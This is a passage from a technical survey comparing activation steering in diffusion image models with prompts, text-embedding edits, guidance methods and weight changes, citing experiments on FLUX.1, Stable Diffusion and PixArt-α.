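In another experiment, Meral and colleagues froze the original model and used reinforcement learning to train only the vectors. The vectors achieved 104.6% of the original gain for legible text and 103.6% for human preference.

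#### How one vector can help with different prompts

The vector doesn't contain the words that a prompt asks for, so the frozen network has to supply them. Joint attention shows how the same shift can have different effects. Suppose an image token gives a share $m$ of its attention to the text. If every text key moves by $\delta_k$ and everything else stays fixed, the new share $m'$ satisfies

$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\,e^{q^{\top}\delta_k/\sqrt d},$$

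where $q$ is the image token's query and $d$ its length. If $m$ is 20% and the exponential factor is 2, the share rises to 33%. For another image token the factor might be 0.5, which lowers the share to 11%. In a U-Net's cross-attention, image tokens attend only to text, so the same shift in all the keys cancels out.

Meral and colleagues tested this route by making the image tokens attend to text keys and values from the unsteered model. Only 20.5% of the steering gain for legible text and 10.5% of the gain for human preference remained. The models trained with reinforcement learning also lost about three quarters of their gains.

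#### Early steps again

Using only the vectors for the early half of the steps kept 95% of the steering gain for legible text and 82% for human preference, while using only the late vectors kept 14% and 17%. The early advantage must come from how the network responds, because the sampling formula alone would give the late vectors more effect. The early half covers only $t = 1$ to $0.75$, so the same velocity shift would move the image three times as far over the late half. A stronger response to early steering fits the general pattern of denoising from coarse to fine.

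#### Limits of the result

The title *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* overstates the paper's evidence. The experiments show that adding constant vectors is enough to produce most of the reward gain, but not that reinforcement learning itself works by adding such vectors. Meral and colleagues do not claim that the vectors are necessary.

Constant vectors were also less effective than weight changes at teaching a model something new. After ordinary fine-tuning taught FLUX.1-dev the faces of six fictional people, vectors fitted to the fine-tuned models recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness. Weight changes with the same number of parameters recovered 81% to 91%. The vectors often reproduced a person's general appearance but not their identity.

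### One vector for many locations

A transformer has no small spatial map to edit, so users have to decide whether to add the same vector to every token. Meral and colleagues achieved broad improvements with a shared vector, but removing a particular object may require separate vectors. In a version of *SHIFT* that steers attention outputs, separate vectors for each text token reduced the Snoopy score from 28.3 to 15.9, while their average reduced it only to 22.8. The separate vectors also changed pictures of other characters more, so part of their advantage may come from a stronger edit.

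Text-stream vectors have no image location, which makes local edits difficult. *SHIFT* tried to remove glasses, hats and smiles. Going from the lowest strength to the highest reduced the share of images that still contained the target from 80% to 49%, but raised LPIPS outside the affected region from 0.273 to 0.535.

A different problem with averaging over image tokens is that a few outliers can dominate the result. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few patches in FLUX.1 had updates 120 to 160 times as long as the median. Removing the longest update made no visible difference to the picture. But if 0.5% of patches have updates 140 times as long as the rest, they account for about 99% of the total squared length, so a least-squares fit would mostly describe patches that don't affect the attribute. Butt and colleagues therefore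 leave out the patches with the longest 1% of updates.

### Where a straight direction fails

Increasing the strength of a fixed vector moves an activation along a straight line, but the intermediate stages of a visual change may not lie on that line. Suppose straight, wavy and curly hair have activations $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$. The vector from straight to curly is $(2,0)$. Adding any multiple of it to the activation for straight hair leaves the second coordinate at 0, so no strength produces the activation for wavy hair.

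Butt and colleagues looked for such curves in FLUX.1 using ten concepts with five ordered levels each, such as hair from straight to coily. They generated all five levels from the same noise and recorded the image-stream update at block 18, the last block with separate streams. They measured how far each intermediate level lay from the line between the endpoints, on a scale where 0 means on the line and 1 means at a right angle to it. Every intermediate level scored above 0.4, and most above 0.7.

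Their method, KANSteer, fits a curve $\gamma(z)$ through the levels. An encoder $e(x)$ estimates where an activation $x$ lies along the curve, and the edit moves it forward by $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \gamma\big(e(x)+\alpha\big) - \gamma\big(e(x)\big)$$

If $\gamma$ is a straight line, this becomes ordinary activation addition. On a curve, the vector to add depends on the starting point. In the hair example, going from straight to wavy adds $(1,1)$, and going from wavy to curly adds $(1,-1)$.

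With a fixed vector, hair often stayed straight as the strength increased and then suddenly became curly. KANSteer produced wavy hair in between. The table gives averages over the ten concepts, with FID measured against pictures generated directly from prompts for each level.

| Model | Directional CLIP: line | Directional CLIP: curve | FID: line | FID: curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
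| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |

Butt and colleagues fitted the curves only on one-step activations, so a curve can also transfer to samplers with more steps. Curves fitted to the first three levels extended to the last two levels better than lines did (FID of 62 versus 89).

The straight vector did better than the curve at changing a spring tree to autumn in one step, with a directional CLIP score of 0.155 against 0.098. Curvature may explain only part of KANSteer's average improvement. A straight line captures 75% of the variation in the fitted hair curve, yet the linear method's predicted changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.88 for KANSteer. KANSteer also computes a different vector for each patch, which could give it an advantage even on a nearly straight path. Comparing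 KANSteer with separate straight vectors between neighbouring levels would help show how much the smooth curve adds.

A straight direction can still work over a short range, as when Asyrp adjusts the strength of a smile. Sudden changes along a line also occur outside transformers, and Yong-Hyun Park and colleagues saw them in Stable Diffusion's U-Net.

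## How does steering compare with prompts and text embeddings?

The simplest way to get a picture of an older person is to put "old" in the prompt. Steering is most useful for changes that prompts control poorly, such as setting exactly how old the person looks or removing an object that the prompt mentions. The evidence for these advantages is uneven, because many experiments compare steering methods with each other rather than with a carefully written prompt.

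### Where each control acts

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text encoder runs once on a prompt such as "a photo of a person" and turns it into a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The U-Net's 16 cross-attention layers then use the same vectors at every denoising step.

Writing "old" before "person" in a prompt adds a vector for "old" and changes the vectors for "person" and every token after it, because the encoder computes each token's vector partly from the tokens before it. An embedding edit keeps the original words and adds a direction for age to the vector for "person". A steering vector leaves the text unchanged and changes the image features, at the cross-attention outputs or another layer such as the bottleneck. After a bottleneck edit, the decoder's cross-attention layers use the prompt again. "Person" doesn't specify an age, so it shouldn't cancel the edit, but "young person" might.

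The attention formula shows how an embedding edit differs from a steering vector. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of token $j$, $m_{ij}$ the attention weight that location $i$ gives it, and $W_V$ the matrix that turns embeddings into values. Adding $\alpha\Delta$ to the embedding of token $p$ changes the weights to $m'_{ij}$, and the layer's output at location $i$ changes by

$$\alpha\,m'_{ip}\,W_V\Delta + \sum_j \big(m'_{ij}-m_{ij}\big)\,W_V e_j.$$

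The first term is a fixed vector, $W_V\Delta$, multiplied by the attention weight on the edited token. If the weight on "person" is 0.5 at a location on the cheek and 0.05 at one in the background, the cheek receives ten times as much of the age vector. An ordinary steering vector at the same layer would add the same amount to both. The second term appears because the edit also shifts attention between tokens.

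An embedding edit becomes ordinary steering if it adds the same $\Delta$ to every token. The shift in the keys then cancels out, and since the attention weights sum to 1, every location receives $\alpha W_V\Delta$. Meral and colleagues prove this for cross-attention in general. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, any uniform embedding shift is therefore equivalent to a set of steering vectors, one for each of the 16 cross-attention layers. But most sets of steering vectors can't be produced by a uniform shift, because a full set contains 12,480 numbers per step and a shift contains only 768.

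Text edits and activation addition are harder to tell apart in transformers such as FLUX.1, which update the text tokens in every block. *SHIFT* steers those updated tokens, so it is a mix of the two.

### Directions in the text embedding

No series of phrases leads smoothly from "person" to "old person", and a prompt with several adjectives often makes a model ignore some of them. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) gets a continuous scale from the embedding instead. It encodes two contrasting prompts and subtracts the vectors for the noun they share:

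$$\Delta = e_{\text{person}}(\text{"an old person"}) - e_{\text{person}}(\text{"a young person"})$$

The average over many such pairs gives the direction for age. This applies the mean-difference method to the text encoder's output, so finding the direction requires no image generation. A user then adds $\alpha\Delta$ to the vector for one noun. In "a woman standing next to a man", this can make the woman older without changing the man's age. Asyrp can't select one person to edit in this way.

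The subtraction works because the vector for "person" carries information about an adjective written before it. It fails for attributes written after the noun, because "person" has the same vector in "a person with freckles" as in "a person", and the difference is zero.

Simple differences can also pick up unrelated changes. Directions for attributes such as a vehicle's price sometimes also altered a car's orientation or a bicycle's size. The paper therefore also trains directions, using the frozen diffusion model's own loss. A preliminary experiment added noise to one captioned picture and adjusted $\Delta$ so that the model, given the caption, predicted the clean picture more accurately. The trained edit moved generated pictures towards the target. Applying only the part for the subject's token changed mainly that subject. An edit learned from a picture of a woman gave a man similar lips,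 eyebrows and make-up without changing his gender. Large edits sometimes changed the picture abruptly over a short range of strengths, as steering vectors can.

*ELROND* (2026) also adds a direction to one token's embedding, but nobody has to name the attribute first. For each concept, it generates 10,000 pictures with SDXL, collects 10,000 gradients, and extracts directions from them with PCA or a sparse autoencoder. So activation steering isn't the only way to find attributes that are hard to put into words, although a person still has to look at the edits to see what each direction does.

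### Other ways to use text

#### Negative prompts

A negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. If $n$ is the negative prompt, the guided noise estimate changes by

$$-(w-1)\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,n) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

At a guidance scale of $w = 7.5$, this subtracts 6.5 times the effect of the unwanted words. At $w = 1$ it subtracts nothing, so a negative prompt has no effect in a distilled model that runs without guidance, a limitation that steering doesn't have.

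#### Switching the prompt

A sampler can start with the prompt "a photo of a person" and switch to "a photo of an old person" partway through, so the early steps form the layout without the word "old". After the switch, the guided estimate differs from the one the first prompt would give by the guidance scale $w$ times the difference between the two prompted estimates.

Switching later should preserve more of the original picture but weaken the edit, because the text has less influence late in denoising. Age is a difficult case because Yong-Hyun Park and colleagues found that it responds to edits at $t = T$, along with other broad attributes. A late switch might therefore add wrinkles and grey hair without changing the shape of the face. A user can also delay an embedding edit, which the 2024 embedding paper lists as a way to reduce unrelated changes.

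#### Prompt-to-Prompt

Amir Hertz and colleagues introduced Prompt-to-Prompt in 2022 to keep the layout while changing the words. It generates two pictures from the same noise, one for each prompt. In the cross-attention layers, it combines the attention weights $M$ from the original picture with the values from the new prompt:

$$\text{output} = M_{\text{original}}\,V_{\text{new}}$$

Each location then gives "person" the same weight as in the original picture, so the person tends to stay in the same place. A newly added word such as "old" uses its own weights because it has no counterpart in the original prompt. The swap usually applies to only some of the denoising steps, so that the shape can still change a little.

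Users can also multiply a word's attention weights by a constant. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* found that this didn't give reliable gradual control over an added adjective. Reducing the weight of "old" to zero doesn't restore the original picture, probably because the text encoder works from left to right, so the vector for "person" still contains the effect of "old".

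#### Semantic guidance

In 2023, Manuel Brack and colleagues proposed semantic guidance, which adds a separate guidance term for each attribute. For an attribute prompt $a$, such as "old person", the guided estimate is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s\,M \odot (\epsilon_a - \epsilon_\varnothing),$$

where $\epsilon_\varnothing$, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_a$ are the estimates with an empty prompt, the main prompt and the attribute prompt. The mask $M$ keeps only the entries where the attribute prompt makes the largest difference, which limits changes elsewhere. A negative $s$ removes the attribute, and starting the extra term after a few steps helps preserve the layout. The strength $s$ is separate from $w$, as it is in the three-run formula that Wang and colleagues use for steering. The main difference is that semantic guidance gets its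 direction afresh from the prompt at every step, while a steering vector is ready before sampling begins.

#### Concept Sliders and the costs

Rohit Gandikota and colleagues developed Concept Sliders in 2023. Each slider is a small LoRA weight change trained for one attribute, and multiplying it by a larger number strengthens that attribute. This gives gradual control, but it affects every suitable subject in the picture and takes a training run for each attribute.

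The table compares the costs. Ordinary guided sampling already takes two network runs per step.

| Control | What it changes | Preparation | Extra network runs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording or a prompt switch | Prompt | None | None |
| Negative prompt | Prompt for the second guidance run | None | None |
| Embedding direction | Vector for one token | Encoding prompt pairs, or training | None |
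| Prompt-to-Prompt | Attention weights | None | Two, for the second picture |
| Semantic guidance | Noise estimate | None | One per attribute |
| Concept Slider | Model weights | Training | None |
| Activation addition | Image features | Recording activations, or training | Usually none |

Once the vector exists, activation addition takes as little compute as a longer prompt. Preparing the vector is worthwhile only if someone uses it many times, or if no prompt wording gives the same result.

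### Setting the strength of an attribute

Researchers compared steering with prompting in PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with cross-attention. They computed mean differences from 35 pairs of prompts and added them to the cross-attention outputs of the prompted run. Steering often matched or exceeded direct prompting on CLIP similarity, especially for styles and some other broad attributes. Raising the steering strength gradually intensified a happy or surprised expression, whereas direct prompting tended to produce a single strong expression. The surprise vector also worked on a cat, although it came only from prompts about people.

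The steered pictures didn't always look like the prompted ones. For example, "plushie cartoon" can refer to a texture, a shape or a set of colours, and the vector emphasised a different mixture of these than the prompt did. Local details were also harder to control than broad attributes.

#### Activation transport

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) replaces the added vector with a map that can also rescale each activation. The method, AcT, records activations for ordinary captions and for the same captions with style words appended. For each channel, it fits a straight line that turns the distribution of ordinary values into the distribution of styled ones:

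$$T(z) = \omega z + b, \qquad z' = (1-\lambda)\,z + \lambda\,T(z)$$

Activation addition is the special case $\omega = 1$. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for ordinary captions, and mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5 for styled ones. The map is then $T(z) = 0.5z + 4$. A value of 4, two standard deviations above the ordinary mean, becomes 6, which is two standard deviations above the styled mean. Adding the mean difference of 3 would instead give 7, which is four standard deviations above the styled mean and therefore unusual even for a styled picture.

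The strength $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 applies the whole map. In a four-step version of SDXL, full strength raised the share of pictures with the desired style from about 12% to 95% and kept about 80% of the similarity to the original caption. The experiment covered six styles, including anime and watercolour, and used 2,048 captions to fit the maps and 512 to test them. The style was strongest at $\lambda = 1$ in both SDXL and FLUX.1. ITI-C, a competing steering method, needed a strength of 2 in SDXL and 1 in FLUX.1, so users would have to find the right setting for each model.

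The guidance scale is a poor substitute for this kind of control. In the AcT experiments, lowering it in SDXL to weaken an art nouveau prompt removed most of the pictures' content along with the style.

AcT fits its maps one layer at a time. LinEAS, introduced in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), trains the maps for all layers together, so training can account for each map's effect on later layers. In a one-step U-Net model, it used only 32 ordinary and 32 styled prompts. Ten people compared edits from three steering methods on 100 sets of pictures and chose LinEAS 63% of the time and the runner-up 24%.

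The image tests did not compare steering with direct prompting, but a test on a language model did. LinEAS combined two requested concepts in 19% of the generated texts, while a prompt asking for both succeeded in 17%. This small difference suggests that a plain prompt can work nearly as well as steering when the user can name what they want.

#### Ageing in five stages

In one case from Butt and colleagues, prompts give better intermediate stages than a fixed vector. For the concept of age in FLUX.1, they used prompts for a preteen, a teenager, a young adult, a middle-aged person and an elderly person. As with hair, a straight steering vector skipped the stages in between, while their curved path, KANSteer, passed through middle age.

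At the "young adult" stage in FLUX.1-dev, the straight vector had changed the picture much more than the curve had (LPIPS 0.493 against 0.142). It also matched the intended change less well (directional CLIP score 0.137 against 0.241). Because the five prompts define the correct stages, this experiment can't show whether the prompts themselves space the ages evenly.

### Removing something the prompt mentions

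Image models handle negation badly. SDXL may draw a pink elephant when the prompt asks for a plate of food and adds that "a pink elephant is missing". *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* tested this problem with pink elephants, white bears and gorillas. Its method, AcT, learned to map activations for captions that included one of these animals to activations for the same captions without the animal. The experiment then applied the map to 512 new captions with added phrases such as "a gorilla cannot be seen anywhere".

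AcT removed the animals from SDXL and FLUX.1 images while keeping much of the remaining content. ITI-C, which adds a fixed vector found with a linear classifier, removed them only at strengths that also destroyed the rest of the image. Whether steering works for this task therefore depends on the form of the edit.

Negative prompts also failed in the paper's examples from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. The guidance formula may explain why, since the elephant also appears in the main prompt, within the negated phrase. If mentioning it shifts the noise estimate by $\delta$ in either run, the main prompt contributes $7.5\,\delta$ and the negative prompt subtracts $6.5\,\delta$. This leaves $\delta$, as much as the phrase would contribute without guidance. If the four-step SDXL ran without guidance, the negative prompt had no effect there.

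Someone who writes their own prompts can avoid the problem by deleting the phrase about the elephant. The results matter more for a service that has to filter other people's prompts, which may not name the unwanted object. Gaintseva and colleagues give the example of "a mouse from Disneyland", which can produce Mickey Mouse even though the prompt has no "Mickey" token whose embedding or attention weights an editor could change. The editor can still name Mickey separately in a negative prompt, in semantic guidance, or in the prompts used to compute a steering vector.

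#### Why subtraction can fail

Subtracting a steering vector is less reliable than adding one. In the PixArt-α experiments, subtraction often failed to suppress the concept, probably because the prompt kept reinforcing it through cross-attention. Adding the vectors of two concepts usually gave coherent pictures, but subtracting one vector from another was much less stable.

The more successful removal methods do more than reverse an addition. CASteer adjusts the removal to each location, and AcT learns a map specifically for removal, much as Li and colleagues trained a separate "anti-sexual" vector.

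Changing the weights can still remove more unwanted content than steering. In the nudity tests of Gaintseva and colleagues, the weight-based method MACE left nudity in 18% of pictures from the MMA-Diffusion prompts, compared with 58% for CASteer. It also had lower rates on two of the other four prompt sets, by smaller margins. But MACE lowered the TIFA score, which measures how well pictures match ordinary captions, from 0.803 to 0.711. Its pictures also differed more from the original model's, with an FID of 52, compared with 28.5 for CASteer.

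### Steering only the pictures that need it

A steering vector can affect every picture, even those that don't need the edit. In *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found that linear steering for safety often lowered image quality on harmless prompts. They built a dataset of 2,300 closely matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts to develop a conditional alternative.

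Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to an existing steering method. Their method, DSAS, trains a logistic regression at each layer to recognise activations that contain the unwanted concept. If $T(h)$ is the steered activation, the edit becomes

$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h), \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta^\top h + b)}}.$$

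The gate $g$ is close to 0 where the concept seems absent, which leaves the activation almost unchanged, and close to 1 where the concept seems present. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues skip layers where the regression is less than 75% accurate.

One experiment tested whether an edit could blur only pictures containing a chosen object, as a harmless substitute for censoring offensive pictures. The objects were a banana, a phone, a castle, an apple, an astronaut and an elephant. Training for each object used 32 prompts about it, 32 versions of those prompts asking for a blurry picture, and 32 unrelated prompts. Without the gate, a plain mean-difference vector in a one-step U-Net blurred related and unrelated pictures equally. With the gate, it blurred the related pictures more strongly and left the others closer to the originals.

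The gate usually failed to confine the blur to the object, possibly because the training activations were averaged over whole pictures, without labels for the part containing the banana. The image experiment didn't compare the gate with a simple text filter that adds "blurry" to any prompt containing the word "banana", so it doesn't show how much the gate improves on one. In principle, the gate has the advantage when the model draws a banana that the prompt didn't mention.

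Some side effects appear only across many pictures, so checking only whether each picture matches its prompt would miss them. When Meral and colleagues used their human-preference vectors in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, pictures generated from the same prompt had 52% of the original model's diversity and 54% of its colour variation. The model that the vectors imitated showed nearly the same losses, so the vectors reproduced its drawbacks along with its improvements.

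### Is a steering vector only a prompt in another form?

Many steering vectors are computed from pairs of prompts, so they may only repeat the effect of adding those words to the prompt. The cross-attention calculation partly supports this, since a uniform change to the text embeddings is exactly equivalent to a set of steering vectors. A vector computed from "old person" and "young person" also gets its information about age from the text encoder.

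But steering vectors can produce effects that are hard to get by adding the same words to every prompt. Meral and colleagues compared several fixed changes to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Change | Fitted numbers | Gain in preference score | Gain in text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 288,768 | 1.43 | 0.324 |
| Offset to the conditioning vector used by normalisation layers | 6,144 | 0.42 | 0.032 |
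| Extra words in the prompt | 0 | 0.06 | 0.011 |
| Guidance scale of 7.5 instead of 4.5 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.040 |

The steering vectors improved text accuracy about 30 times as much as adding requests for high quality or "clear, legible text" to the prompt. In work that Meral and colleagues cite, a prompt token fitted to similar models recovered 7% to 32% of the gains from reinforcement learning, much less than Meral and colleagues' vectors did. A fitted token is a fairer comparison than a handwritten phrase, although it has far fewer adjustable numbers than the vectors.

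Meral and colleagues fitted their vectors to models that reinforcement learning had already improved. Their results show that a constant vector can do more than a constant phrase, but not that vectors from ordinary prompt pairs have the same advantage. Some methods find vectors without prompts that name the attribute. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* finds its directions by classifying pictures generated from general prompts, and Haas and colleagues found an eye-closing direction by differentiating the network.

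Another way to test the objection is to add a text-derived vector directly to image features. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, using three models that generate text and images with the same network, one token at a time. These aren't diffusion models, but they allow a direct test because text and image tokens pass through the same layers. The researchers ran 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad" through the models, averaged the differences between the paired activations at the last token, and added the result while the model generated image tokens.

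A language-model judge compared each steered picture with the unsteered one and chose the one that showed more of the concept. For age, vectors computed from text had 1.02 to 1.87 times the effect of vectors computed from images, depending on the model and layers. The upper figure is less impressive because two of the models had weak image-derived vectors. The left–right direction mostly failed to transfer. A vector for formal language produced more formal clothes and rooms.

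So a direction learned from words can work on image features without those words. In these models at least, the vector seems to represent something more general than a phrase. But it isn't necessarily a better control than the phrase. In the FLUX.1 ageing experiment, a prompt could produce stages of ageing that a straight vector skipped.

### Do CLIP scores favour one side?

CLIP similarity is higher for pictures that strongly display the named attribute. This can favour steering, because an experimenter can keep raising a vector's strength until the score peaks but often tries only one wording of a direct prompt. A fairer test would use several wordings and guidance scales, and compare the methods at the same distance from the original picture. The PixArt-α result would be more convincing with such a test.

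A high CLIP score can also hide damage to the picture. AcT and ITI-C both did well on CLIP-based style measures, although ITI-C often exaggerated the style and distorted the subject. When Rodríguez and colleagues compared LinEAS with AcT, the average CLIP similarities were 0.30 for LinEAS and 0.29 for AcT, but people preferred the LinEAS pictures by a wide margin. The score can also understate a visible change when the original pictures already have the attribute. Many of PixArt-α's people looked young before steering, so making them visibly younger changed the CLIP score only modestly.

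Text-based methods can benefit too, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 gets its prompt embeddings from a CLIP text encoder, and an edit that CLIP represents well may score better than an equally visible edit that it represents poorly. Comparing the picture with a negated caption would be particularly misleading, because the word "elephant" may affect the CLIP score while "no" has little effect. The AcT removal test avoids this by checking whether the picture is closer to "a picture of a pink elephant" or "a picture of something".

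Butt and colleagues choose each edit's strength with one vision-language model, SigLIP2, and score the results with another, CLIP, which reduces the risk of tuning the edits to the metric that scores them. Other measures don't use CLIP. Meral and colleagues' text-accuracy test checks whether the requested words are legible, and steering did much better on it than the extra prompt words. In a separate comparison, 25 raters preferred pictures steered for legible text to the original model's in 60% of cases, and pictures steered for human preference in 64%. This comparison didn't test steering against a better prompt, so it doesn't show whether one would have done as well.
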